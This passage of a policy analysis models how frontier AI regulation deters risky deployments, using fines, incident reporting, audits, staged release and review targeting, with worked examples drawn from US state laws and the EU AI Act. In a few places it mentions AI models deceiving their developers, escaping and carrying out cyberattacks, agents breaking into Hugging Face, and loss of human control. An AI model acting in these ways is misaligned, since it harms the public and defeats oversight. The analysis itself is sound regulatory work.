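With an equal revenue split, a downstream floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer would earn too little by relying on it. Floors between 0.375 and 0.5 reduce safety. A floor of 0.5 or above cannot make the product less safe than before, but it may leave the downstream firm with almost no profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any split that gives both companies a share of the revenue, some weak downstream floor reduces safety, provided costs rise in the way assumed here. The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer gets more of the revenue, which is a concern if frontier developers have more bargaining power.

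Floors on both companies can make the product safer and both companies more profitable. In the last row of the table, each company's profit is a third higher than without any law. Each would gain if both invested more, but neither can rely on the other's promise to do so. For example, once the developer has invested, the downstream firm does best by adding only 0.25. The law makes both promises credible, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation. The result requires well-chosen floors.

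A newer model casts doubt on the backfire. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one developer that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. In that model, a minimum safety level for the downstream firms never reduces the developer's investment. A weak minimum has no effect, and a strict one can make firms give up the technology.

Tsoy attributes the difference to competition and bargaining, which Laufer and colleagues treat more simply. The timing of the deal probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the companies divide the revenue before anyone invests, so the developer keeps its share even if it does nothing for safety. In Tsoy's game, they negotiate the access fee after the developer has invested, and a less safe model earns a lower fee. A regulator could look at real contracts to judge which game fits better. If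 contracts fix the price long before the model is finished, the backfire is more plausible.

Neither model is a good guide to catastrophic risk. Tsoy excludes it and also assumes perfect enforcement. In the game of Laufer and colleagues, safer products earn more, so the developer invests in safety even without a law and has an investment it can cut. If customers pay nothing extra to reduce a risk to strangers, a developer that cares only about money invests nothing in reducing it. A minimum safety requirement on downstream firms can't lower that investment any further, though the firm that meets the requirement may have no access to the model's training.

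A duty on one company can change how much safety work another does, and this could also apply to disclosure. If the law makes hospital software companies publish safety tests, the frontier developer may run fewer tests of its own and tell the regulator that its customers cover the rest. Those customers may in turn assume that the developer has already done the testing. This extends the theory, and neither paper proves it. The numerical results also don't carry over, because a duty to publish a test result doesn't require the result to be good.

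To counter this, each company should have to disclose which risks it has tested and which it leaves to the other. The regulator can then compare the two lists and find risks that neither has tested. Responsibility for weapons risks should stay with the frontier developer, since only it can change what the model learned in its original training.

### Meeting the requirement but not its purpose

Suppose the law makes developers disclose whether an outside evaluator tested the version that went on sale. A developer can give the evaluator three days and no access to the model's tools, and then truthfully answer yes.

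In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) use "proxy compliance" to describe a company meeting a visible requirement while doing less to prevent harm than would be best for society. In their model, a developer chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much to spend on preventing harm. A customer then decides whether to adopt the system and how closely to monitor it. If harm occurs, the regulator can punish the developer only if there is evidence.

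The developer makes its system only as auditable as the rules require, because further openness would cost money and make punishment more likely, and the customer has already agreed to buy. How much harm the developer prevents depends on how likely evidence is to emerge. Evidence is less likely to emerge if customers can't easily switch suppliers, because they then gain less from discovering a problem and so monitor less.

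In the worked example, the chance of harm is 60 per cent if the developer does nothing. Preventing all of the harm would be best for society. The visible requirement is the same in every row of the table.

| Setting | Harm prevented | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Switching is hard, no independent audits | 23 points | 37% |
| Switching is easier, no independent audits | 33 points | 27% |
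| Switching is easier, strong independent audits | 60 points | 0% |

An inspector who looked only at compliance would see no difference between the three developers. The zero in the last row comes from the model's simple form and shouldn't be taken as a forecast.

Visible requirements can still reduce harm in the model. If customers did no monitoring, a developer in the example would prevent 18 points of harm, and doubling the required level of auditability would raise that to 33. But this assumes that meeting the requirement makes the system easier to check. If a law measures auditability by the number of pages or tests, a developer can double the number without making the system easier to check, and the improvement disappears.

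Burnat and Davidson consider four countermeasures. Independent audit rights are the most effective in their model because, if strong enough, they raise prevention to the best level no matter how hard it is for customers to switch suppliers. Incident reporting gives the regulator evidence that doesn't pass through the developer's own audit arrangements. Penalties for the harm itself work even when audits find little. Making it easier to switch suppliers gives customers a reason to monitor.

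The last of these works best when harm falls on the customer, who then has a lot to gain from spotting it. Risks that fall mostly on other people have to be caught mainly through audits and incident reports.

Audits and reporting duties can also become formalities. Burnat and Davidson warn that auditors and the companies they audit may share an interest in appearing rigorous, and that a reporting duty achieves little if companies leave incidents out or nobody follows up the reports. Their results are theoretical and use illustrative numbers, and the model covers one developer making one choice. It leaves out concern for reputation, which might lead a developer that sells to the same customers every year to do more than the minimum.

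A practical check that follows from the model is for a regulator to pick a few results in a filing without warning, have an independent party repeat those tests on the deployed version, and compare the scores. If a developer's own scores improve every year while the independent ones don't, it is probably optimizing for the scores it reports.

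## Putting the penalties of current laws into the calculation

Catching a developer that optimizes for its own test scores achieves little unless the developer loses something as a result. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws aimed at frontier developers. Their maximum fines range from $1 million to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, or more than $1 billion for the largest developers.

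### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect the same day, but developers have until 2028 to publish safety frameworks and hire auditors. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules on 2 August 2026. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way of complying with the Act. The table shows the legal position as of early December 2026.

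| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same | Suppliers of general-purpose models in the EU; the strictest duties normally start at 10^25 operations |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | A summary of the training data |
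| What they send to the regulator | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months | Same, plus a statement of owners and contacts | Same as New York | A notice that a model will cross the threshold; under the Code, a safety framework and model reports |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Internal use | Confidential summaries | Confidential summaries | Confidential summaries | Partly covered, without specific disclosures |
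| Who checks | Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services reviews incident reports | A private auditor every year from 2028; state officials review incident reports | The AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
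| Power to stop a deployment | None | None on safety grounds; $1,000 a day for operating without the filed statement | Same as New York | Can restrict or withdraw a model |

The three state laws are very similar, and all shorten the incident deadline to 24 hours when someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's gives the regulator slightly more control. The regulator must agree to any schedule other than quarterly summaries, whereas a developer in California can choose any reasonable schedule. New York's regulator can also add reporting requirements by regulation, without another legislative vote.

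None of the three states bans a risky deployment as such. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, doesn't report an incident, or ignores its own safety framework. A developer that writes a permissive framework and follows it owes no penalty for a release that a fully informed regulator would have stopped. It can also loosen its framework first, and then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. That apparently leaves time to release a model before outsiders have read the new rules.

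The definition of an incident is narrow too. An escape or theft of model weights counts only if it kills or injures someone. A developer must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and any model that deceives the developer outside a test in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an escaped model carried out a cyberattack that only exposed data, the developer would often not have to report it. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that supporters of stricter regulation want a lower threshold for this reason.

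### What a million-dollar fine deters

In the running example, the regulator catches 10 per cent of risky deployments, so the expected fine under SB 53 is at most

0.1 × $1 million = $100,000

The developer in that example gains $50 million, 500 times as much. New York and Illinois can each fine a repeat offender up to $3 million, which would deter gains below $300,000. If all three states imposed their maximum fines on a repeat offender for the same conduct, the $7 million total would deter gains below $700,000.

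The size of the fine limits deterrence here much more than the shortage of reviewers does. Even if California examined every filing and found every flaw, a single maximum fine would deter only violations that gain a developer less than $1 million.

The maximum fine applies to each violation, so the attorney general could seek several fines at once. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a developer that ignores its framework for 30 days commits one violation or 30. But at a 10 per cent chance of detection, it would take fines for 500 violations to deter the developer in the example.

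Lawmakers originally planned larger fines. California cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53. New York cut its figures from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. These tenfold cuts mattered less than it seems, because even the original fines would have deterred gains of only $1 million to $3 million in the example.

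Fines of this size can still make developers publish documents. Anyone can check whether a framework is on a company's website, so detection is almost certain, and posting an existing document costs far less than $1 million. The fines are much weaker against a developer with something to hide. In the earlier testing example, a developer that reported a flaw lost $40 million through delay. California keeps incident reports confidential and has no power to delay the model, so an honest report does less damage to the company and the temptation to hide a flaw is smaller.

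The fines also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A start-up that trained a frontier model with investors' money would have to report the same incidents but would face no fine under these clauses for failing to do so.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. Low fines may have made the bill easier to support, but the companies may equally have wanted their rivals to have the same duties.

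### Fines that grow with turnover

The EU's maximum fine is in a different range. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives it as 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum is $1.2 billion, and the expected fine in the running example is

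0.1 × $1.2 billion = $120 million

That exceeds the $50 million gain. The fine would deter the developer until the chance of detection fell to about 4 per cent, so it would still work if opacity halved that chance.

This calculation assumes the Commission imposes the maximum fine. The Act requires fines to be proportionate, and the fine for a first offence may be much lower. A fine of $400 million, a third of the maximum, would deter only deployments that gain the developer less than $40 million, and the developer in the example would go ahead.

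OpenAI is roughly this size, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (August 2026). But a run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, and the EU bases its fines on turnover in the previous financial year, which can be much lower for a fast-growing company. If last year's turnover was $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million and the deterred gain falls to $60 million.

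A run rate of $40 billion is about $110 million a day. The EU's maximum fine deters gains of up to about 1.1 days of revenue, and SB 53's deters gains of up to about 80 seconds of revenue. The EU figure hardly depends on company size, because 10 per cent of 3 per cent is 0.3 per cent of a year's turnover. A richer developer faces a larger EU fine but usually also gains more from each day it saves.

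### What a delay costs the developer

The developer's existing models keep selling while the new one is delayed, so a day's revenue overstates what the developer gains by avoiding a day's delay. Suppose, using invented percentages, that the new model would raise revenue by 10 per cent, or $11 million a day, and that half of that would go on the computing power to run it. Each day of delay would then cost the developer $5.5 million in profit.

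| Delay avoided | Gain from risk | Loss needed to deter it at 10% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days | $50 million | $500 million |
| 22 days | $120 million | $1.2 billion |
| 90 days | $495 million | $5 billion |

On these assumptions, the EU's maximum fine would deter a developer from skipping a safety delay of up to three weeks, but not one of three months. For a three-month delay, the fine would have to exceed 12 per cent of turnover.

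Even $5.5 million a day may be too high, since many sales are delayed rather than lost. A business that signs a one-year contract a week late still pays for a year. The figure can also be too low if a rival releases its model during the delay, because customers who leave that week may stay away for years. A developer that omits a safeguard entirely, rather than just avoiding a delay, keeps saving money for as long as the safeguard is missing. The revenue comparison is therefore most misleading for a short delay with no rival close behind.

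### Orders, injunctions and reputation

The loss if caught, F, also includes the other consequences of detection, some of which can exceed the fine. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to add safeguards, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw it from the EU market. Suppose a company earns a fifth of its $40 billion annual revenue in the EU, or $22 million a day. If it has already replaced its older models with the withdrawn one, it could lose all of that revenue, and its losses would pass the maximum fine after 55 days. If customers can return to the previous model and the company loses only a tenth of its EU revenue, its losses would take a year and a half to pass the maximum fine.

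The threat is greatest for a model that many customers already depend on. A regulator will also hesitate most to carry it out in that case, because European businesses would lose the model too.

Unlike a fine, an order prevents further harm and still works when the possible damage exceeds everything the company owns. But it may come too late to take away the gain. A developer that skips a nine-day delay and qualifies for the extra 15 business days has the full $50 million before its report to the AI Office is due. An order deters this developer only if it costs the developer more than that.

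SB 53 itself lets the attorney general seek fines but not halt a model. It also lets courts issue injunctions to protect employees who report dangers. A court must consider how retaliation would frighten colleagues when deciding whether to grant an injunction, and the order stays in force during an appeal. This protection could raise the chance of detection without using reviewers' time. However, it covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier version also covered contractors, but lawmakers removed them.

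SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place, and breaking those laws may lead to larger losses. California's attorney general has already sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks. Damages or a court order to change how a company trains its models could add more to F than the $1 million fine.

Publicity could also deter violations. By the mining study's estimate, news of an imminent danger order would reduce the value of a $100 billion company by $390 million. If a proven violation of SB 53 had the same effect, the total loss, including the fine, would be $391 million and would deter gains below about $39 million. Almost all of that deterrence would come from investors' reactions. AI investors may not react as mine investors did, so this calculation shows only how easily reputational losses could exceed the fine.

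Investors can't react to a violation until they learn of it, and because California keeps incident reports confidential, the public would probably first learn of one when the attorney general sued. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may be the most useful ground for such a suit, because customers and investors can understand the accusation that a company misled them about a danger. The ban exempts statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, so the attorney general would also have to address what the company knew at the time.

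### The EU's first requests for information

The AI Office began using its powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining them, by sending a letter headed "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the Office's earlier supervision as very cooperative. The Office now expected developers to have checked which of the Act's categories their models belong to, written the required documentation and appointed a representative. It also expected them to have signed the Code of Practice or found another way to meet its requirements.

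Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55, which requires them to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

Refusing to answer is itself a violation, as Stan notes, and carries the same maximum fine. This helps a regulator with few staff, because writing a question takes hours rather than months and the regulator always knows whether it has received an answer. Since detection is certain, a $1.2 billion fine deters a developer from withholding a document unless hiding it is worth more than that. When the regulator has to find a hidden flaw, the same fine deters only gains of up to $120 million.

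A false or incomplete answer also breaks the law, but the staff have to check the answer to find out. A developer with a weak safety case may therefore do best to reply on time and at great length. The Office can counter this by making narrow requests, such as for a list of every test the developer ran on a named model.

If the answers are not enough, the Office can evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code. If the evaluation raises a serious concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. Before that, the Office can hold talks with the developer, who may offer commitments. Each step takes more expertise than the last, so how seriously developers take the first letter depends on whether they think the Office could carry out an evaluation.

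According to Mätzler, the Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. These channels could improve detection cheaply. With the 5 per cent chance of outside exposure assumed earlier, a $1.2 billion fine would deter violations that gain a developer up to $174 million, instead of $120 million.

### California's next steps

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that prepare for outside checks. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess the safety of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that a later order by Newsom gives state officials until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification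 organizations and until 1 December 2027 to complete key work on the registry. In the order, Newsom treats compulsory verification as a further step and asks experts whether the law should require it.

The experts' report is dated 16 November, and Newsom presented it two days later. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describe its main proposals. The second column of the table shows the calculation for these proposals.

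| Proposal | Likely effect on the developer's calculation |
|---|---|
| The state, rather than each company, sets baseline safety standards | A risky deployment could itself become a violation |
| Licensed organisations test models during training, development and deployment | More filings get a serious review, and earlier |
| Developers report more kinds of incident, within 48 hours | Hidden problems are more likely to come out |
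| The state can order an immediate shutdown in an emergency | The loss if caught rises, and the gain stops |
| The state can limit the use of AI to design its successors, and developers disclose the computing power they use to automate AI development | Moving risk inside the company becomes harder |

The first proposal would close the largest gap in SB 53, because a developer could no longer avoid a violation by writing an easy framework for itself. But Random Lengths News mentions no increase in the $1 million maximum fine. If the maximum stays the same, a single fine for breaking the state's standards would still deter only violations that gain the developer less than $100,000 in the running example. Deterring more profitable violations would depend on the shutdown power and on reputation.

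The shutdown power would be narrow. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that, to order a shutdown, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that humans would lose control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift it once the danger passed.

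These limits protect developers from careless use of the power. They also exclude most risky deployments, where the danger is serious but nobody can show that it is imminent. To use the power at all, the state would need people who could recognise a serious and imminent threat within hours.

The recommendations aren't binding, and California has no such power today. State legislators can propose bills from 7 December 2026. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign them.

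### Washington and the state laws

Federal policy could weaken or replace the state laws. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) describes a Republican-backed budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision before passing the bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days later, according to the National Law Review. An executive order can't repeal a state law. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

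By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. Nobody has tested how far the contract exception goes, but it could matter to companies that sell models to the armed forces.

The states have also set conditions under which federal rules could replace theirs. California and New York can let developers follow federal rules on incident reports instead of their own, if the federal rules are at least as strict. Illinois would let a federal law replace its whole Act, but only if that law requires comparable independent audits. Congress could ignore these conditions and override the state laws with a weaker one.

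The federal measures so far are voluntary. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on what the Associated Press called "self-policing". The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that breaks it pays no fine and risks only its reputation and the administration's goodwill.

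If Congress replaced the state laws with commitments of this kind, developers in the running example would escape at most $700,000 in expected fines. The larger loss would be the duties to publish frameworks and report incidents, whistleblower protections, and the chance for states to pass stronger laws. American developers that sell in Europe would still face the EU's fines and its power to withdraw a model.

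## Allocating scarce reviews and adding outside reviewers

The European Union can take a dangerous model off its market, but only if its AI Office acts. If nobody there reads the developer's report, the model stays on sale, so a shortage of reviewers lets risky deployments through. If developers needed approval before selling a model, the same shortage would create a queue. In the running example, the regulator can examine 4 of the 20 filings it receives each year. Under the EU's rule, developers release 16 models a year whose filings it hasn't read. If approval were required, 16 models would be waiting after one year and 32 after two.

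### When silence blocks

Parliament chose the second rule for tall buildings in England. It created the Building Safety Regulator after the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London killed 72 people. Apps, in *‘Assure yourself, and you will have a much easier time assuring us’*, calls the regulator's approval of a design a "hold point", because building work cannot begin without it. The law gives the regulator 12 weeks to decide on a new high-rise. In the table, the August figures come from Housing Today (2026) and the November figures from the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026).

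| | August 2025 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to approve a new building | 43 weeks | 22 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Approvals as a share of decisions on new buildings | 39% | 92% | 95% |
| Median time for repairs such as replacing cladding | 43 weeks | 33 weeks | 32 weeks |

Even after a year of improvement, the Building Safety Regulator takes much longer than the law allows, because applications arrive almost as fast as it closes them. In 12 weeks of spring 2026, it received 705 applications, closed 729 and still had 1,505 in progress (Building Safety Regulator, 2026). At 61 closures a week, that is 25 weeks of work. The queue would have to halve for the average wait to fall to 12 weeks, which would take more than seven years at that pace.

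A queue for review can delay safety improvements. *Delays caused by Building Safety Regulator approvals leave leaseholders unsafe, say Lords* (Tuahene, 2025) reports a parliamentary committee's finding that the delays held up or discouraged the removal of dangerous cladding. An AI developer that wanted to replace a flawed model with a safer one would also have to wait. At the invented figure of $5.5 million a day used earlier, a 20-week wait would cost the developer $770 million, more than the loss that deters a risky deployment in the running example.

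On the other hand, applicants have a strong reason to write clearly when they can't proceed until the regulator responds. According to Apps, the regulator's early data showed that it approved only 31 per cent of applications and turned away 44 per cent because they lacked the right information. Some applicants had not shown that the foundations could support the building. The regulator now finds that well-prepared applications move about 50 per cent faster than poor ones. This fits the earlier prediction that developers prefer clear safety cases under a licensing system. But approvals may also have risen because reviewers became more lenient after months of criticism, and the figures can't distinguish this from an improvement in the applications.

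Applicants also choose when to file. Before a new levy on building took effect on 1 October 2026, applications for high-rise buildings rose from 17 in July to 64 in September. They fell to 6 in October. These builders wanted to avoid a charge, not a careful reviewer, but the shift shows how easily companies can move a filing by a few weeks.

A short compulsory wait may suit AI better than either extreme. The regulator could hold every model for nine days after receiving a complete filing, and then keep holding only the 4 it selects for review. In the earlier example of delay, a developer gained about $50 million by skipping nine days of safety work. If it has to wait nine days anyway, it may as well do the work, so G falls to almost zero even for filings that nobody reads. The rule does little to stop developers from skipping safety work that takes three months, and the wait costs each developer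 $50 million even if it has nothing left to fix. The nine days must start only when the filing is complete, or developers will submit a thin one early to start the clock.

### Limited testing before wide release

A regulator can also let a few people use an AI model before deciding on full release. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, derives a two-stage policy from an economic model. If the regulator expects the AI model's harm to be smaller than its benefit, it permits full release at once. Otherwise it permits a test on a limited number of users, then uses the results to approve full release or order withdrawal.

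Suppose one million people would each get $100 a year of benefit from a model. Each user would cause others either $30 or $330 of harm a year, and the regulator puts the chance of the higher figure at 40 per cent. The expected harm is $150 per user, so full release loses $50 million a year on average, while a ban gains and loses nothing. A one-year test on 10,000 people that reveals the true harm loses $500,000 on average. But there is a 60 per cent chance that the test shows the harm is low, in which case full release gains $70 million a year. The test is therefore worth $42 million on average in the following year alone.

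Guerreiro and colleagues also work out how large the test should be:

test users = κ × the smaller of 1 and (α × Λ × N ÷ κ)^(1/(1 − α))

N is the number of potential users, and κ is the number of users at which the test is certain to be informative. Λ is the expected later gain divided by the expected loss during the test, here 42/50, or 0.84. α lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means that even a few users reveal a lot. In the example, the formula gives the full 10,000 users unless testing with only a few would inform the regulator almost as well.

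A government could instead tax the developer for the harm its model does, but this fails if the developer is more optimistic than the regulator. A developer that puts the chance of high harm at 10 per cent expects harm of only $60 per user, so it would release the model to everyone even if it had to pay for all the harm. A tax set in advance at the regulator's estimate of $150 would prevent that, but an optimistic developer may then want a larger test than the regulator does, because it expects a good result. To correct for this, the regulator would have to know what the developer believes, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. The two-stage policy doesn't require that knowledge, and it still works when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay.

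Three of the model's assumptions limit how far this applies to frontier AI. The first is that the developer and the regulator both see the test results, so the model leaves out opacity. The second is that harm grows with the number of users, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had no customers. The third is that the regulator can reverse the release. If it can't, as with published weights, Guerreiro and colleagues find that a test has no value and the regulator should permit or forbid the release according to the expected harm.

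Where those assumptions roughly hold, staged release raises d, because reviewers have evidence from real use, and lowers G, because the developer earns little from a small test. It may lower a, since the regulator must now decide twice about each model. A developer could undermine staged release by choosing unusually careful test users or by gradually widening the "limited" release. The regulator should therefore fix the users, the length and the pass mark before the test begins, and keep the release limited until it approves a wider one. Developers can also restrict a release voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic, which announced a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks.

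### Choosing which filings to review

A regulator that picks filings to review at random needs no information about them, and no developer can avoid a review by lobbying. But a minor update is as likely to be reviewed as a model that might help people make weapons.

A regulator can make better use of the same staff by setting the review rate according to how much a developer stands to gain. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies an office that pays out benefits or loans and can check only some of the claims. The office announces an audit rate for each size of claim, and applicants then respond in whatever way is worst for the office. The best rates make all false claims about equally attractive, so the office audits larger claims more often and the smallest not at all.

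Suppose 5 of the 20 filings are for full releases, where the gain from risk is $100 million, and 15 are for restricted releases, where it is $25 million. With d at 0.5 and F at $500 million, the regulator has to review 40 per cent of the full releases and 10 per cent of the restricted ones, or 3.5 filings a year. Deterring everyone with a single rate would take 8 reviews. Developers will try to get the lower rate, for example by filing for a restricted release and widening it later, so the regulator has to check that a release belongs in its category as well as checking the safety argument.

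In this model, the office can't do better by changing its rates after it sees the claims. This result assumes that each applicant is too small to affect the overall pattern, which isn't true of a handful of frontier developers. Larger penalties never hurt, because this office, unlike the regulator in the inspection game, commits to its rates in advance.

Regulators often also have a good idea of who is breaking the rules. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test how much that knowledge helps. They doubled the inspection rate for a group of factories but chose the additional inspections at random. Compliance improved only slightly. The regulator had been visiting the factories it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year, while half of all factories got less than one visit.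 The random inspections found fewer of the worst offenders. Using a statistical model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number chosen at random.

An AI regulator can't expect that ratio, because it has no warning sign as visible as a smoking chimney and little experience of which developers are reckless. Discretion also lets officials favour companies they like. A small regulator could choose three of its four reviews by judgement and one at random, and use the random one to test its judgement.

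That random review may also help keep regulators looking when they expect to find nothing. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Dynamic Monitoring*, model an inspector who wants the data that inspections produce. Such an inspector stays vigilant, and violations become rarer. In the basic inspection game, developers took the risk in 10 per cent of filings because a review cost $10 million and had to avert that much harm to be worthwhile. If each review also produced data worth $4 million, it would have to avert only $6 million in harm, and the share would fall to 6 per cent.

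### Closer scrutiny for past violators

Regulators can get more compliance from a small inspection budget by using firms' past conduct to choose which ones to inspect. *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (Harrington, 1988) offers an explanation for why most American firms obeyed pollution rules although inspections were rare and fines were small. In its model, a firm that fails an inspection moves to a watch list, where inspections are more frequent, and can return to the ordinary list by passing one. Firms on the watch list comply partly to avoid a fine and partly to get off the list.

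Suppose that F is only $220 million. If the regulator reviews 20 per cent of filings at random, the expected loss is $22 million, and every developer takes the $50 million risk. Suppose instead that the regulator reviews 10 per cent of filings from the ordinary list and 40 per cent from the watch list, and that a clean review removes a developer from the watch list one time in four.

- On the ordinary list, a developer expects to lose $11 million per risky deployment, so it still takes the risk and makes $39 million.
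- On the watch list, the chance of detection is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 per cent, so F alone threatens $44 million, which is not enough.
- Detection also costs the developer its one-in-four chance of leaving the list. Leaving is worth about $260 million, because the $39 million advantage lasts 6.7 filings on average, so that chance is worth $65 million.
- The total threat on the watch list is 20 per cent of $285 million, or $57 million, and the developer waits.

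In the long run, a third of filings come from developers on the watch list. The regulator still does 4 reviews a year, but risky deployments fall from 20 to about 13.

The watch list raises a for past violators, and it raises F because detection now also costs them future profits. It doesn't stop first offences, which may be tolerable for a factory but not for a model that could cause a catastrophe. It also has little effect on a developer that expects its next model to win the race, since such a developer won't care about reviews five years from now. Companies have good reason to contest every finding in court to stay off the list, which also uses up staff time.

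### Why extra monitoring can achieve little

Regulators could use AI to read more filings or to watch models in use. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, warn that this may not reduce harm unless the regulator invests enough. In their model, a firm caught breaking a rule can pay to redesign its conduct so that it breaks the rule in a new way, which the regulator then has to detect.

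These invented figures show why there is a threshold. A developer earns $10 million a month from a feature that breaks a safety rule. Each time the regulator catches it, the developer pays a $10 million fine and can spend $20 million on a modified version.

| Average time to catch each version | Earned per version | Fine and redesign | Response | Cases per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $120 million | $30 million | Redesign | 1 |
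| 6 months | $60 million | $30 million | Redesign | 2 |
| 2 months | $20 million | $30 million | Stop | None after the first |

When the regulator halves the time it takes to catch each version from 12 months to 6, it has twice as many cases and the harm continues. Redesigning stops being profitable only when the regulator catches each version in under three months. If the developer also uses AI to cut the price of a redesign to $5 million, that limit falls to six weeks, so catching each version in two months is no longer enough. A developer could respond to safety reviews similarly, by training its model to refuse the exact requests that exposed a flaw without fixing the flaw itself.

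*Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* distinguishes detecting a case from recognising a new pattern of conduct, and argues that results depend on how fast an agency learns new patterns. The paper concerns competition law, but this argument should apply to AI safety too. A reviewer who understands why a model failed will recognise the next version of the failure sooner than one who only recorded it.

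False alarms matter as much as detection when people have to check what the software flags. Suppose a tool scans 1,000 claims in safety cases, 20 of which hide a serious problem, and the staff can check 58. A sensitive tool flags 18 of the 20 but also a tenth of the sound claims, or 116 claims in all. The staff can check half of these, so they find about 9 problems. A less sensitive tool flags only 14 of the 20 and 2 per cent of the sound claims, or about 34 in all. The staff can check all of these and find the 14 problems.

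AI monitoring can check every filing, but it raises the chance of catching a violation only if people can follow up. Developers may also learn to write filings that the tool passes. If the best tool for reading safety cases is a model made by one of the companies that file them, using it creates a conflict of interest.

### Auditors and the companies that pay them

Regulators with few staff often bring in people from outside. In the last full week of June 2026, 220 of the 335 people working on applications to the Building Safety Regulator came from outside it. Inside Housing's *BSR triples its rate of Gateway 2 decisions* (2026) reports that quarterly decisions rose from just over 200 to more than 700 during 2025, as the regulator began to batch applications and gave new buildings to a central unit. It does not attribute any particular share of the increase to the outside staff.

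Unlike those experts, who work for the regulator, a private auditor usually works for the company it audits. A second experiment in Gujarat shows that this arrangement can make audits inaccurate. Many factories there had to have a private audit of their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher.

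A two-year experiment changed the auditing rules for about half of 473 factories. Auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other engineers repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories they audited reduced pollution.

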